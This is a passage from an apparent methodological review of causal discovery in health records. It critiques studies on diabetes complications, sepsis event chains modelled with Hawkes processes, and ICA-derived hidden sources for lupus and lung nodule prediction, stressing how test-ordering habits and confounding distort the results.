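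Shen and colleagues measured precision as the share of edges that were not incorrect. They counted an edge as incorrect if no published evidence linked the two events, or if a trial had shown that one does not affect the other. For example, diabetic patients with higher blood glucose have more strokes, but trials that lowered glucose did not prevent strokes. Only 14 of the 175 trials they considered were usable, and these established 19 effects and ruled out 18. The 23 events form 253 pairs, so for most pairs a known correlation was enough for an edge to count as correct, and an algorithm could score well by linking events that merely occur together.

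The recall figures are even easier to achieve. The new method found 18 of the 19 known effects, but an effect could count as found if the graph linked the two events only indirectly, through a third. FGES on the raw data found all 19, even though 71% of the edges in its graph were wrong.

Shen and colleagues had used a more demanding test of direction in the preprint. They checked whether arrows followed the natural course of disease, from mild to severe and from a disease to its complications. On the raw data, 37.5% of the FGES edges that they could check this way ran backwards, including one from diabetes to pre-diabetes. None of the new method's edges did. However, the new method drew arrows from a diagnosis of high blood pressure to later complications such as kidney failure, but none from blood pressure itself to those complications. This is a mistake, because removing a diagnosis from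 the record would not prevent kidney failure, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge it in the preprint.

### Two hospitals, two sets of habits

When the team ran the method separately on the Fairview data, 60 of the 74 edges found at either site (81%) appeared at both. Of the 14 edges found at only one site, Shen and colleagues attribute seven to differences in population and policy, four to events with no clear order, and three to different degrees of confounding. Mayo doctors, for instance, tested for diabetes with fasting glucose, while Fairview doctors used HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. An edge from high fasting glucose to a diabetes diagnosis could therefore appear only at Mayo.

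Some of the differences would matter to a doctor. In 74% of the Fairview samples, an arrow ran from treatment for abnormal blood fats to coronary artery disease. According to the researchers, LDL cholesterol leads to both the prescription and the disease. This is confounding by indication, in which a treatment looks harmful or helpful because of the kind of patient who receives it. A doctor who read the arrow as cause and effect might wonder whether to stop the drugs.

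At Mayo, the arrow between high blood pressure and its treatment ran from the high reading to the drug in every sample. At Fairview, according to the preprint, it ran from the drug to the high reading in 29% of samples and never the other way. (The published table lists the same 29% as running from reading to drug.) A likely reason for the reversal is that 31.5% of Fairview patients already had treatment on record in the earlier window, but only 4.5% had a high systolic reading. If the drugs were working, a treated patient's first high reading might come years after the prescription and count as new. The preprint lists this arrow under data errors, along with three others that run from a measurement to a treatment. The published paper attributes all four to each institution's own criteria for diagnosis and treatment, and says that none of the differences between the sites implies incorrect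 physiology, which is hard to accept for an arrow from blood pressure drugs to high blood pressure.

The 81% agreement is evidence against chance, since random noise would not produce the same edges twice, but it is weaker evidence of causation. Both health systems are in Minnesota, more than 90% of the patients at each are white, and the doctors presumably follow similar guidelines. If a shared habit of ordering tests creates a false edge, that edge will appear at both sites and count as a successful replication.

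### How the process of care enters the data

Agniel and colleagues studied all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year and examined how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted survival three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), having the test on record predicted survival, whatever the result. Patients who had the test usually had a worse outlook, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol, they had a better one, probably because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

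They then compared two simple models for each test, both of which included age, sex and race. One added the test result, and the other added the timing: the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Among the 174 tests where either addition helped, timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Timing helps predict survival because doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who seem well. Some of the effect may also be biological, because certain blood values vary over the day. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept the models simple, so the finding does not mean that timing would predict survival better than a full set of clinical data.

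Sicker patients also have more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia at Columbia University's medical centre and two affiliated hospitals. They measured how sick each patient was by the class the anaesthetist had assigned, from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone with severe disease that constantly threatens life. Most other severity scores are calculated from the record, so using them would have been circular. In the year before the anaesthetic, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as class 1 patients, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. A researcher who keeps only patients with enough data for a time-series algorithm will therefore mostly keep the sick ones.

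Abnormal results lead to further tests, so periods of illness are overrepresented in health records. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Researchers had found a 24-hour rhythm in the blood glucose of intensive care patients and attributed it to the body clock. A later analysis showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff sampled sicker patients more often. When the analysts weighted each value by the time it covered, the rhythm became much weaker.

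Recent prediction models still pick up information from how often doctors order tests. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients. It predicted individual complications with an average AUROC of 0.734, where 0.5 is chance. A model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned reached 0.649. A causal graph built from the same data may show one blood value affecting another when the link actually comes from the doctor's suspicion.

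### An edge made by ordering alone

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, high glucose and thyroid disease are unrelated. Of the 100 patients with high glucose, 20% have an abnormal thyroid value, as do 20% of the other 900. Doctors test everyone's glucose. They then order a thyroid test for 90% of the patients with high glucose, as part of a fuller work-up, and for 30% of the others.

| | High glucose | Normal glucose |
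|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Thyroid tests ordered | 90 | 270 |
| Abnormal thyroid results on record | 18 | 54 |
| Share of all patients with an abnormal result on record | 18% | 6% |

If the analyst counts an event whenever the record contains an abnormal result, thyroid abnormalities look three times as common after high glucose. The thyroid test comes later, so time order supports an arrow from glucose to the thyroid. A larger sample would only increase the algorithm's confidence in that arrow. Shen and colleagues recognise that a patient who isn't tested for a disease is not under observation for it, but they required only blood pressure readings for inclusion, not glucose or cholesterol tests.

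Analysing only the patients who had both tests solves the problem here, since 18 of 90 and 54 of 270 are both 20%, but it can fail if doctors choose whom to test differently. Suppose they order thyroid tests for tiredness, which high glucose and thyroid disease both cause. They test everyone who has either condition and 10% of the remaining 720 patients. All 100 patients with high glucose are tested, and 20 have an abnormal result. Among patients with normal glucose, 252 are tested and 180 have an abnormal result. The rates are now 20% and 71%, so high glucose appears to protect against thyroid disease.

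Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data* that, under their assumptions, dropping patients with missing values never removes a true edge from the PC algorithm's graph but can add a false one. A false edge appears between two unrelated variables only when both influence something, such as tiredness, that affects whether a value gets recorded. Filling the gaps with a typical value is no safer, and *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) warns against both deleting incomplete rows and replacing missing values with the median.

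### Modelling the act of measurement

A better approach is to treat whether someone ordered a test as a variable. Tu and colleagues do this in MVPC, a version of PC. MVPC first runs PC, using whatever values are available for each independence test. It then finds variables that predict whether each value is missing and uses them to identify edges that selective testing might have created. Finally, it simulates or reweights the data to resemble the full set of patients and retests only those edges.

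In the imaginary clinic, MVPC could remove the false edge if the clinic recorded which patients were tired. If it didn't, the thyroid value would in effect influence whether it was measured, which the method assumes never happens. Kervezee and colleagues observe that records show what happened and when, but not why. Doctors often order a test because of their impression of the patient, which is recorded at best in a free-text note.

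Some statistical models represent the unrecorded reason as a hidden variable. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, give each patient a hidden score U, which might reflect frailty or access to care. Leaving out the recorded characteristics and some additional random variation, their model has three parts:

visit rate = baseline rate · exp(σU)

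P(test ordered at a visit) = Φ(a + δU)

test value = b + θU + noise

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If δ and θ are both positive, the patients whom doctors test most often also have the highest values, and a simple average of the record will be too high. The two decisions need separate equations because most visits involve no test. In the outpatient data the team analysed, the median patient with at least one glucose result had glucose measured at 9.1% of visits.

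In simulations, correcting for visits while ignoring the decision to test was often worse than making no correction. In one scenario, the error in the estimated effect was about 0.51 with the partial correction, 0.19 with an ordinary model and 0.001 with the joint model. The joint model did less well when earlier results influenced when patients came back, as they do in practice. Its error was then 0.33, compared with 1.07 for the ordinary model. The joint model also assumes that each patient's hidden score stays fixed, which may be reasonable for years of outpatient visits but can't represent someone who deteriorates overnight. It estimates how one chosen characteristic relates to one test value, and nobody has shown that it would produce a correct graph of many variables.

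Simpler precautions help in particular situations. Lübberstedt and colleagues worried that the tests just before a diagnosis might be part of the work-up for it, so they excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the last blood sample. Predictions became somewhat worse for most complications but stayed better than chance, which suggests that they did not depend only on the work-up. They also note that laboratories run many tests as fixed panels. A sodium value usually shows that someone ordered a panel, not that anyone suspected a sodium problem, so selective ordering should have less effect on edges between values from the same panel. Algorithms for irregular sampling can handle the uneven gaps between tests, but they do not by themselves correct for the reasons behind the gaps.

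Measurement can also affect a patient's condition, but MVPC, like most methods of its kind, assumes that recording a value has no effect on the other variables. A hospital doctor who finds a dangerously high potassium level treats it within the hour, whereas the same level keeps rising if nobody measures it. The next recorded value therefore depends on whether someone ordered the previous test, and a correction for missing data that doesn't account for this will give wrong estimates of what the untested patients' values would have been.

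## Event chains before sepsis at an Atlanta hospital

The diabetes study could group events into two-year windows, but sepsis can develop within hours. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Granger Causal Chain Discovery for Sepsis-Associated Derangements via Continuous-Time Hawkes Processes*, searched the records of the Grady hospital system in Atlanta for sequences of events that typically precede sepsis. They cite research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. In their view, an alarm alone gives doctors little information to act on, and showing the chain of events behind it could help them check the warning and adjust treatment.

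The data cover 863 septic patients (409 from 2018 and 454 from 2019) and 2,129 patients without sepsis (960 from 2018 and 1,169 from 2019). The septic patients met Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The others scored at least 2 on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems. This comparison makes sense because sepsis is hard to tell from other causes of organ failure.

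### From 37 measurements to 18 derangements

The team started with 31 laboratory tests and six vital signs, averaged within each hour. Clinical experts grouped them into 18 "derangements", each of which counts as an event when a measurement crosses a threshold. Renal dysfunction, for example, means creatinine above 1.3 or blood urea nitrogen above 20. The full version of the paper, posted under the same title (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), lists the thresholds. The team also included two treatments, antibiotics and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels), and sepsis itself, for a total of 21 types of event.

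The grouping makes the graph small enough to read, but some labels are misleading. "Oxygen diffusion dysfunction" means a blood oxygen saturation below 92% or an inspired oxygen level above 21%. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, so anyone receiving extra oxygen qualifies, even with normal saturation. The event therefore partly reflects staff decisions to give oxygen. A base excess (a measure of acid in the blood) below −3 counts as both acidosis and tissue ischaemia, so one blood value can create two events.

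On an ordinary ward, staff may take vital signs only every eight hours. As in the diabetes study, a derangement enters the data only if someone measures it.

### How a Hawkes process works

The model is a Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. Eichler, Dahlhaus and Dueck (2016), in *Graphical Modeling for Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Nonparametric Link Functions*, note that researchers first used it for earthquakes, where each shock temporarily makes others more likely. In the Grady version, an event can also make others less likely. The rate of events of type i at time t is

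λ_i(t) = max{0, μ_i + Σ α_ik · e^(−β(t − s))},

where the sum runs over all earlier events, k is the type of each one and s is its time. The background rate μ_i applies when nothing has happened yet. The coefficient α_ik is the amount by which an event of type k raises or lowers the rate, and β sets how fast that effect fades. The maximum is there because a rate can't be negative.

Suppose a patient's background rate of kidney dysfunction is 0.02 per hour. A low blood pressure reading adds 0.06 to the rate, an antibiotic dose subtracts 0.06, and β is 0.5 per hour, so each effect shrinks by 39% every hour. The patient's pressure is low at noon, and a nurse gives the antibiotic at 2 pm.

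| Time | Effect of low pressure | Effect of antibiotic | Sum with background | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before noon | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Just after noon | 0.060 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Just before 2 pm | 0.022 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Just after 2 pm | 0.022 | −0.060 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 4 pm | 0.008 | −0.022 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The low reading quadruples the rate. The antibiotic then pushes the sum below zero, so kidney dysfunction is impossible in the model until the sum becomes positive again at 3:17 pm.

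### What a zero coefficient means

Eichler and colleagues proved that one type of event Granger-causes another if and only if its effect on the other's rate is nonzero at some delay. If the coefficient from low blood pressure to kidney dysfunction were zero, the formula for the kidney dysfunction rate would not include the pressure readings, so deleting them from the record would not change any prediction of the next kidney event.

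The proof covers only effects that raise a rate, and it assumes that no two events happen at the same moment. Wei and colleagues apply the result to a model that includes effects that lower a rate, and to hourly data in which several derangements often share a time stamp. They acknowledge that the model can't represent relationships between simultaneous events.

A nonzero coefficient shows only that one event helps predict another. Interpreting it as causal requires assuming there are no unmeasured confounders. Wei and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, but Butler and colleagues call it "least defensible" in intensive care.

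Hidden causes sometimes leave detectable patterns in event data. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (Jin and Huang, 2025) relies on the fact that a hidden process driving two recorded ones affects both with the same pattern over time. This creates a regularity in the correlations that no graph of the recorded events alone would produce. When Jin and Huang hid one type of alarm in data from a mobile phone network, their method detected it. However, the method requires each hidden process to have at least two recorded effects, and it allows only effects that raise the rate of events. It would need to be extended for the Grady data.

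### Fitting the model in two phases

The usual way to fit a Hawkes process is to find the coefficients that make the recorded events most likely. For each type of event, the log-likelihood is

Σ log λ(t_n) − ∫ λ(t) dt,

where t_n are the times of the events and the integral covers the whole period of observation. A good fit has high rates when events happened and low rates otherwise. Negative effects make the integral slow to calculate, because the algorithm has to find the moment when each rate becomes positive again (3:17 pm in the example) after every event. Wei and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the maximum and integrating the sum even where it is negative.

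In the first phase, the algorithm adjusts all the coefficients in small steps and resets any negative ones to zero. If the fit for some type of event could still improve a lot at the end of this phase, the ban on negative values is probably preventing it. The second phase allows negative coefficients for those types only and halves the step size whenever the fit stops improving. As in DYNOTEARS, a penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero.

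Approximating the integral can exaggerate negative effects. In a quiet period, the true likelihood stops improving once the rate reaches zero, but the approximate likelihood keeps improving as the sum falls below zero. If few events happen to follow a treatment, the fit may therefore make the treatment look more inhibiting than it is, although the penalty limits this.

On simulated data, the method recovered the graph more accurately than an earlier method that calculates the integral exactly. In a separate simulation with 20 event types, no hidden causes and 25,000 units of observation time, the recovered graph typically needed 28 corrections among 400 possible edges. The septic patients of 2018 provide only roughly 10,000 patient-hours. The team also found that the results on the Grady data were very sensitive to the step size in the first phase.

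### What the graphs contained

Wei and colleagues fitted one graph to the septic patients of 2018 and another to all patients from that year. Low blood pressure, which they call diminished cardiac output, promoted sepsis in both. Among septic patients, oxygen dysfunction promoted renal dysfunction. The septic graph had more edges between derangements, while the graph for all patients had more strong edges from derangements to sepsis. The team interprets these strong edges as a sign that derangements cause sepsis over time.

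The effects in both graphs fade slowly. The fitted β was 0.03 for septic patients and 0.02 for all patients. If the unit is an hour, as the hourly data suggest, an effect takes 23 hours to halve in the septic graph and 35 hours in the other. Each patient contributed about a day of data at most, so the edges reflect the order of events within that day much more than the delay between them. Many edges are also weak. A coefficient of 0.001 is enough for the strongest of the team's three categories, but in the septic graph it means that each occurrence of the first event adds only about 0.017 expected occurrences of the second over the next 24 hours, or one for every 58.

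The edges into sepsis depend on how the team chose the time window for each record. For septic patients, the 24-hour window ended when they met the definition of sepsis, so sepsis always came last. Because effects fade so slowly, a derangement that recurs during the window has its greatest combined effect near the end, when sepsis appears. In the septic graph, the background rate alone (0.0363 per hour) would produce about 0.9 cases of sepsis per patient over 25 hours. Each patient had one, so the derangements add little overall.

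Low blood pressure is also part of the definition of sepsis, because it adds a point to the SOFA score. Its edge to sepsis would therefore probably appear even if it did not help cause sepsis. Cheng, Gong and Xie (2024), in *Point processes with event time uncertainty*, again found low blood pressure to be the strongest predictor of sepsis in a public dataset, but its place in the definition could explain that result too.

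Antibiotics inhibited most derangements in both graphs. Wei and colleagues call this a key finding and link it to evidence that antibiotics reduce deaths from sepsis. The timing of tests could produce the same edges. When doctors suspect an infection, they often order blood tests and start antibiotics soon after, and the next routine tests may be a day away. Few new laboratory derangements can enter the record in between, whether or not the drug works.

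### Why vasopressors seemed to prevent sepsis

Vasopressors appeared to inhibit both sepsis and antibiotic use. Neither effect is plausible, since these drugs support blood pressure and do not treat infection. In 2018, 15 of the 409 septic patients (4%) received vasopressors during their window, compared with 96 of the 960 other patients (10%).

Wei and colleagues attribute the result to how the hospital records treatment and where they cut off the data. Patients receive vasopressors continuously but antibiotics at intervals, such as every six hours. Many hours with a vasopressor event are therefore followed by an hour with no antibiotic event, even when the patient is on antibiotics. The septic patients' records also stop at the onset of sepsis, so each has only one hour with a sepsis event. Most of these patients were not yet severely ill during the window, so few needed vasopressors.

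The counts of treated patients support this explanation for antibiotics. Among all patients from 2018, 41 of the 111 on vasopressors (37%) also received antibiotics, compared with 274 of the other 1,258 (22%). Patients on vasopressors were more likely to get antibiotics, although the edge suggests the opposite. The reversal probably comes from counting an infusion again every hour. If each of 24 hourly events raised the antibiotic rate, the model would predict more and more doses as the day went on, but antibiotics are given on a schedule, and a negative coefficient can fit that pattern better.

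For sepsis, a difference between the two groups' windows probably matters more. The window for patients without sepsis was centred on the moment their SOFA score first reached 2, so it included up to 12 hours of treatment after their organs began to fail. The window for septic patients ended at onset, so it excluded later treatment. This difference alone would make vasopressors rarer in the septic patients' windows.

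The team suggests representing antibiotics, too, as a continuous treatment. That should help with the edge from vasopressors to antibiotics, but the edge to sepsis would also require comparable windows. Antibiotics pose a further problem because they help define the outcome. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, a study from a hospital in Chongqing, gives the Sepsis-3 rule for suspected infection. A patient must have both antibiotics and a culture, and the second must follow within 24 or 72 hours, depending on which comes first. A doctor's decision to prescribe can therefore determine whether and when a patient counts as septic.

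### Five chains and their p-values

To find chains, the team combined the stronger promoting edges of the septic graph into sequences of two or more events. For each sequence, they counted how many of the patients with all of its events had them in that order. They then compared septic patients with the rest using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. They treated p-values below about 0.1 as significant, and five chains met this threshold in both years.

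| Chain | 2018: septic, others | p (2018) | 2019: septic, others | p (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue ischaemia → oxygen dysfunction | 17 of 22, 20 of 50 | 0.004 | 19 of 25, 35 of 63 | 0.092 |
| Oxygen dysfunction → renal dysfunction → oxygen dysfunction | 35 of 49, 31 of 56 | 0.107 | 49 of 66, 33 of 67 | 0.004 |
| Vasopressors → tissue ischaemia → liver injury | 3 of 4, 3 of 17 | 0.052 | 3 of 6, 2 of 17 | 0.088 |
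| Electrolyte imbalance → acidosis → oxygen dysfunction | 8 of 10, 7 of 24 | 0.009 | 9 of 12, 13 of 32 | 0.088 |
| Acidosis → oxygen dysfunction → high blood glucose | 6 of 7, 13 of 33 | 0.039 | 9 of 15, 13 of 43 | 0.063 |

The five chains in the table have p-values below 0.05 in both years. Another seven were significant only in 2018 and eight only in 2019. The team did not correct for the number of chains tested. An overlap of five is more than chance would usually produce if the chains were independent, but they are not, because many share the same events. Four of the five include oxygen dysfunction, which may mean only that someone gave the patient extra oxygen.

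The chains are also rare. Even if no patient had more than one, only 89 of the 454 septic patients in 2019 would have had one, so at least 80% had none.

A chain is more likely to appear in a longer record, and the septic patients' records had a median length of 25 hours, compared with 17 hours for the other patients. The other patients' windows often began at admission and so lacked the full 12 hours before the SOFA score rose. Suppose oxygen dysfunction and renal dysfunction occur independently, each in a random 5% of hours. Among patients who have both at least once, the sequence oxygen, renal, oxygen appears in 24% of 25-hour records but only 15% of 17-hour records. Repeating the test in 2019 can't rule out this explanation, because the difference in length was the same in both years. The team could have checked by cutting all the records to the same length.

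### Predicting sepsis in 2019

Wei and colleagues predicted sepsis with XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees. They did not use the Hawkes model for this because they considered it too simple and the data too coarse. The basic version of the XGBoost model received each derangement's average over the past 12 hours. The other version also received a yes-or-no value for whether each of the five chains had occurred in those 12 hours. The team trained both on 2018 data and tested them on 2019 data.

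| Result on 2019 data | Without chains | With chains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.721 | 0.779 |
| Sensitivity | 0.730 | 0.793 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects. The improvement looks useful but was not tested independently. The team chose these five chains because they distinguished septic patients in both 2018 and 2019, then tested the model on the same 2019 data. A fair test would have used all 12 chains that passed in 2018, or checked the five on patients from a third year.

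The size of the improvement is also hard to explain. At most 185 of the 1,623 patients in 2019 had any of the five chains, and up to 96 of those did not have sepsis. If each patient counts as one prediction, which the team doesn't specify, the higher accuracy means about 93 more correct predictions. Around 65 of these would be patients without sepsis whom the model no longer flagged, although the chains are supposed to identify patients who do have it. The team tuned XGBoost's settings by cross-validation, and different settings for the two versions might explain part of the gain.

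Other work from the same group suggests that the simple form of the model limits its predictions. Cheng and colleagues tested an ordinary Hawkes process on the public sepsis data, using equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 0.505, no better than guessing. Their own model, which treats event times as uncertain within an hour and lets the effect of an event take any shape over the next eight hours, reached 0.707. It also lets effects change as sepsis approaches, but this added little, since a version with fixed effects reached 0.692. Cheng and colleagues present the resulting graph as a way "to suggest hypotheses" about causes.

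### What an alarm would still need

Wei and colleagues did not build or validate a clinical alarm, though they regard one as a logical next step. They say that a strong prediction model based on the chains is still in progress and may need to be more complex while remaining understandable to doctors. It would also need to better represent how effects fade. In the current model, the effect of an abnormal value starts to shrink immediately, even though a prolonged abnormality may be dangerous when a brief one is harmless. The team also proposes adding terms for the combined effects of abnormal values recorded at the same moment.

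Wei and colleagues also suggest that doctors could use a chain to anticipate a problem, such as renal dysfunction, and change the patient's intravenous fluids in response. Changing the fluids would require evidence that doing so protects the kidneys, and they acknowledge that Granger causality can't provide it. As remedies, they propose allowing for the possibility that an event began before anyone recorded it and simulating how a patient's course would have differed under another treatment.

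## Hidden causes in the diagnosis of lupus and lung cancer

The studies so far looked for causal links between variables that hospitals record. A group at Vanderbilt University Medical Center instead treats the recorded values as effects and tries to recover their unrecorded causes. Lasko and Mesa (2019), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery via Probabilistic Independence*, first tried this on liver diseases that precede liver cancer. The group has since applied it to the larger problems of recognising systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease that can attack many organs, and predicting whether a lung nodule is malignant.

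### From scattered entries to snapshots

In the lung nodule study, described in *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025) started with 9,195 variables from 269,099 patients with a wide range of lung diseases. The variables covered billing codes, laboratory results, medications and demographics. They turned each variable into a curve with one value per day.

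A laboratory curve runs smoothly through the measured points. If a patient's creatinine is 1.0 in January and 2.0 in July, the curve gives about 1.5 in April, even if the kidneys failed in June. A billing code curve shows how often the code appears over time, so a single mistaken code has little effect. A medication curve is 1 while the patient seems to be taking the drug and 0 otherwise.

Variables with no entries get default values. A patient who never had a test gets the population median for that test on every day, and a code that never appears in a patient's record gets a rate of one per 20 years. The guide to cohort data discussed earlier warns against using the median in this way, which makes untested patients look exactly average.

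The team then took 630,000 snapshots of all the curves on random days, about one for every three years of record. The next step ignores the order of a patient's snapshots and relies on the shape of the scatter in the data, as LiNGAM does. The sepsis and diabetes methods instead used time order to decide which way an arrow could point.

### Separating two causes of low albumin

The method assumes that every snapshot is a weighted sum of hidden sources:

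X = AS,

where X holds the snapshots and S holds the strength of each source in each snapshot. Each column of A lists how much one source changes every recorded variable, and the group calls this column the source's signature. Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates both A and S from X alone, by looking for sources that vary independently of each other. Medical researchers had used it before. *Latent physiological factors of complex human diseases revealed by independent component analysis* describes an application to laboratory results from children with five different diseases.

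A made-up example with two sources and two measurements shows how the separation works. Damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine, which lowers the level of albumin, a protein in the blood. Liver disease also lowers albumin, but suppose it puts no protein in the urine. Let P be urine protein and F the fall in albumin, both measured from the average patient in arbitrary units. If K is the hidden kidney damage and L the hidden liver disease, then

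P = K

F = 0.5 · P + L = 0.5 · K + L.

One patient has P = 4 and F = 3, so K is 4 and L is 1. Another has P = 0 and F = 3, so K is 0 and L is 3. Their albumin is equally low, but the first patient's problem is mainly in the kidneys and the second's is in the liver.

ICA has to estimate the 0.5 without measurements of K or L. Most patients have neither disease, so on a plot of F against P they cluster near the origin. Patients with only kidney damage lie along a line with a slope of 0.5, and patients with only liver disease lie along the vertical axis. These two directions are the signatures. If K and L were both Gaussian, the points would form a smooth oval, and many other pairs of directions would produce equally independent sources, so ICA allows at most one Gaussian source.

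The Vanderbilt team extracted 2,000 sources, as many as their computer's memory allowed. In theory there should be one source for each variable, so some of the 2,000 probably blend several causes.

### What a source contributes for one patient

The team next trained an ordinary prediction model on the sources and used Shapley values to divide each patient's prediction among them. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A source's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the model learns the source's strength, taken over every set of other sources it might already know. Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, define it as

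φ_i = (1/p) · Σ_W [ℓ(W and i) − ℓ(W)] / C(p − 1, |W|),

where p is the number of sources, W runs over all sets of sources that exclude i, and C(p − 1, |W|) is the number of such sets with the same size as W. The function ℓ gives the log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) when the model knows only the sources in brackets. In logistic regression on independent sources with an average of zero, φ_i is simply the source's strength times its coefficient.

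Suppose low albumin makes patients' legs swell, with log-odds of −3 + F, or −3 + 0.5K + L in terms of the sources. The first patient's log-odds are 0, a 50% chance of swelling, compared with 5% for the average patient. Kidney damage contributes 2 to the rise of 3 in log-odds, and liver disease contributes 1. A model trained on P and F would attribute the whole rise to albumin, because urine protein adds nothing once albumin is known. Strobl and Lasko argue that prediction models generally pick out the variables closest to the diagnosis, while the problem that needs treatment may be further upstream, like this patient's kidney damage, which giving albumin would not repair.

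### Recognising lupus in the record

In *A data-driven approach to discover and quantify systemic lupus erythematosus etiological heterogeneity* (2025), Barbero Mota, Still and colleagues learned 2,000 sources from 63,775 patients who had taken an antinuclear antibody test, which doctors order when they suspect an autoimmune disease. Three lupus experts then reviewed the charts of 751 patients with at least one lupus billing code and found that 490 had lupus and 261 were "near misses". The team trained models on 70% of these patients to tell the two groups apart and tested them on the rest.

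For the main analysis, the team chose the adaptive elastic net, a form of logistic regression that discards weak predictors. The model used five sources. Two were dominated by billing codes for lupus, one with organ damage and one without. A third represented lupus nephritis, which is kidney inflammation caused by lupus, and a fourth represented typical laboratory results, such as high levels of antibodies to DNA.

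The fifth was a pattern of codes for toxic maculopathy, a rare form of eye damage. The researchers read the notes and found that most of these patients probably did not have it. Long-term use of hydroxychloroquine, a common lupus drug, can harm the retina, so patients taking it need a yearly eye examination. Doctors were entering the code to justify the examination to insurers.

None of these five sources is a cause of lupus in the usual sense. Doctors enter a lupus code because they think the patient has lupus, and the nephritis, the antibodies and the drug are results of the disease or its treatment. Barbero Mota and colleagues define the outcome as the reviewers' label, which comes after everything in the record, so a causal claim is possible, but only about why a reviewer would find lupus in a chart. In an article from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Barbero Mota says that the sources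 "drove the model's recognition of the disease", which is a fair description. The paper's suggestion that such sources could help identify targets for new drugs needs much more evidence.

Barbero Mota and colleagues illustrate the method's explanations with a patient whose autoimmune diagnoses went back more than 30 years and had divided doctors. A rheumatologist eventually confirmed lupus of the skin only, which did not count as a case. The source model gave an 82% probability of systemic lupus, and a model using the recorded variables gave 76%. The team prefers the source model's explanation because it shows that the laboratory, kidney and drug patterns pointed away from lupus but the billing codes outweighed them. That could prompt a doctor to question the codes, but the study did not test whether doctors would notice.

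### Predicting which nodules are malignant

The lung study used 13,252 patients with a newly found nodule and no history of cancer. Within three years, 767 of them received a diagnosis code for lung malignancy. The models used only data up to the day the nodule was found, and the team excluded patients whose cancer diagnosis came within four days of that date. The table compares models trained on the sources with models trained on the original variables. A random forest, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees.

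| Task and model | AUROC with recorded variables | AUROC with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Lupus, adaptive elastic net | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Lupus, random forest | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Lung nodules, random forest | 0.738 | 0.788 |
| Lung nodules, XGBoost | 0.755 | 0.789 |

The sources did worse on lupus and better on nodules, although the p-value for the random forest's improvement on nodules was 0.058. Reducing thousands of variables to 2,000 sources loses information, which probably matters more for lupus, where a few codes and antibody tests are very informative. For nodules, patterns that ICA learned from the much larger group of lung patients may have helped the models.

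In the random forest, the source with the largest average effect towards malignancy was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which added 1.5 percentage points in the patients whose risk it raised. Three lung cancer sources came next, which is surprising because nobody in this group had a cancer code. The model could still use these sources because the other parts of their signatures, such as breathlessness and tobacco use, were enough. Patients who later developed cancer in the upper or lower lobe mostly had values that the model associated with higher risk, and Lasko and colleagues conclude that the model had detected undiagnosed cancer. Many patients without cancer had similar values, so such a signal could at most prompt a closer look.

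Calling these sources causes is harder to justify. An undiagnosed lung cancer doesn't cause the nodule to be malignant, because the nodule usually is the cancer. The patients at higher risk had negative values for the cancer sources. The team found that a record gets a negative value when it matches a cancer signature in everything except the cancer codes. Taken literally, these values mean that having less upper-lobe cancer than average raises the risk of lung cancer. The random forest can still use them because it learns which values go with malignancy, but the source no longer measures how much of the disease a patient has.

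Lasko and colleagues also compared the sources with a published list of causes of nodules and found matching signatures for 12 of 13 malignant causes (92%) and 7 of 23 benign ones (30%). Four of the 12 are cell types of lung cancer, which ICA did not separate. It found three lung cancer signatures that differ by location, and the team counted them as matches for all four types. A match also means only that the signature is among the 2,000 sources, however small its effect on the prediction. The highest-ranked breast cancer source was 183rd by that effect, and the only colon cancer source with a stated rank was 558th.

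### When a source's effect would be causal

Strobl and Lasko prove that the Shapley values identify root causes, assuming that the recorded variables follow a linear model without loops and that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. They also assume that the diagnosis does not affect any recorded variable and that no unrecorded factor confounds the relationships. They write that linearity, the absence of loops and the absence of confounding "likely do not hold with real data". Treatment often creates loops, as when blood pressure affects a drug dose that in turn affects blood pressure.

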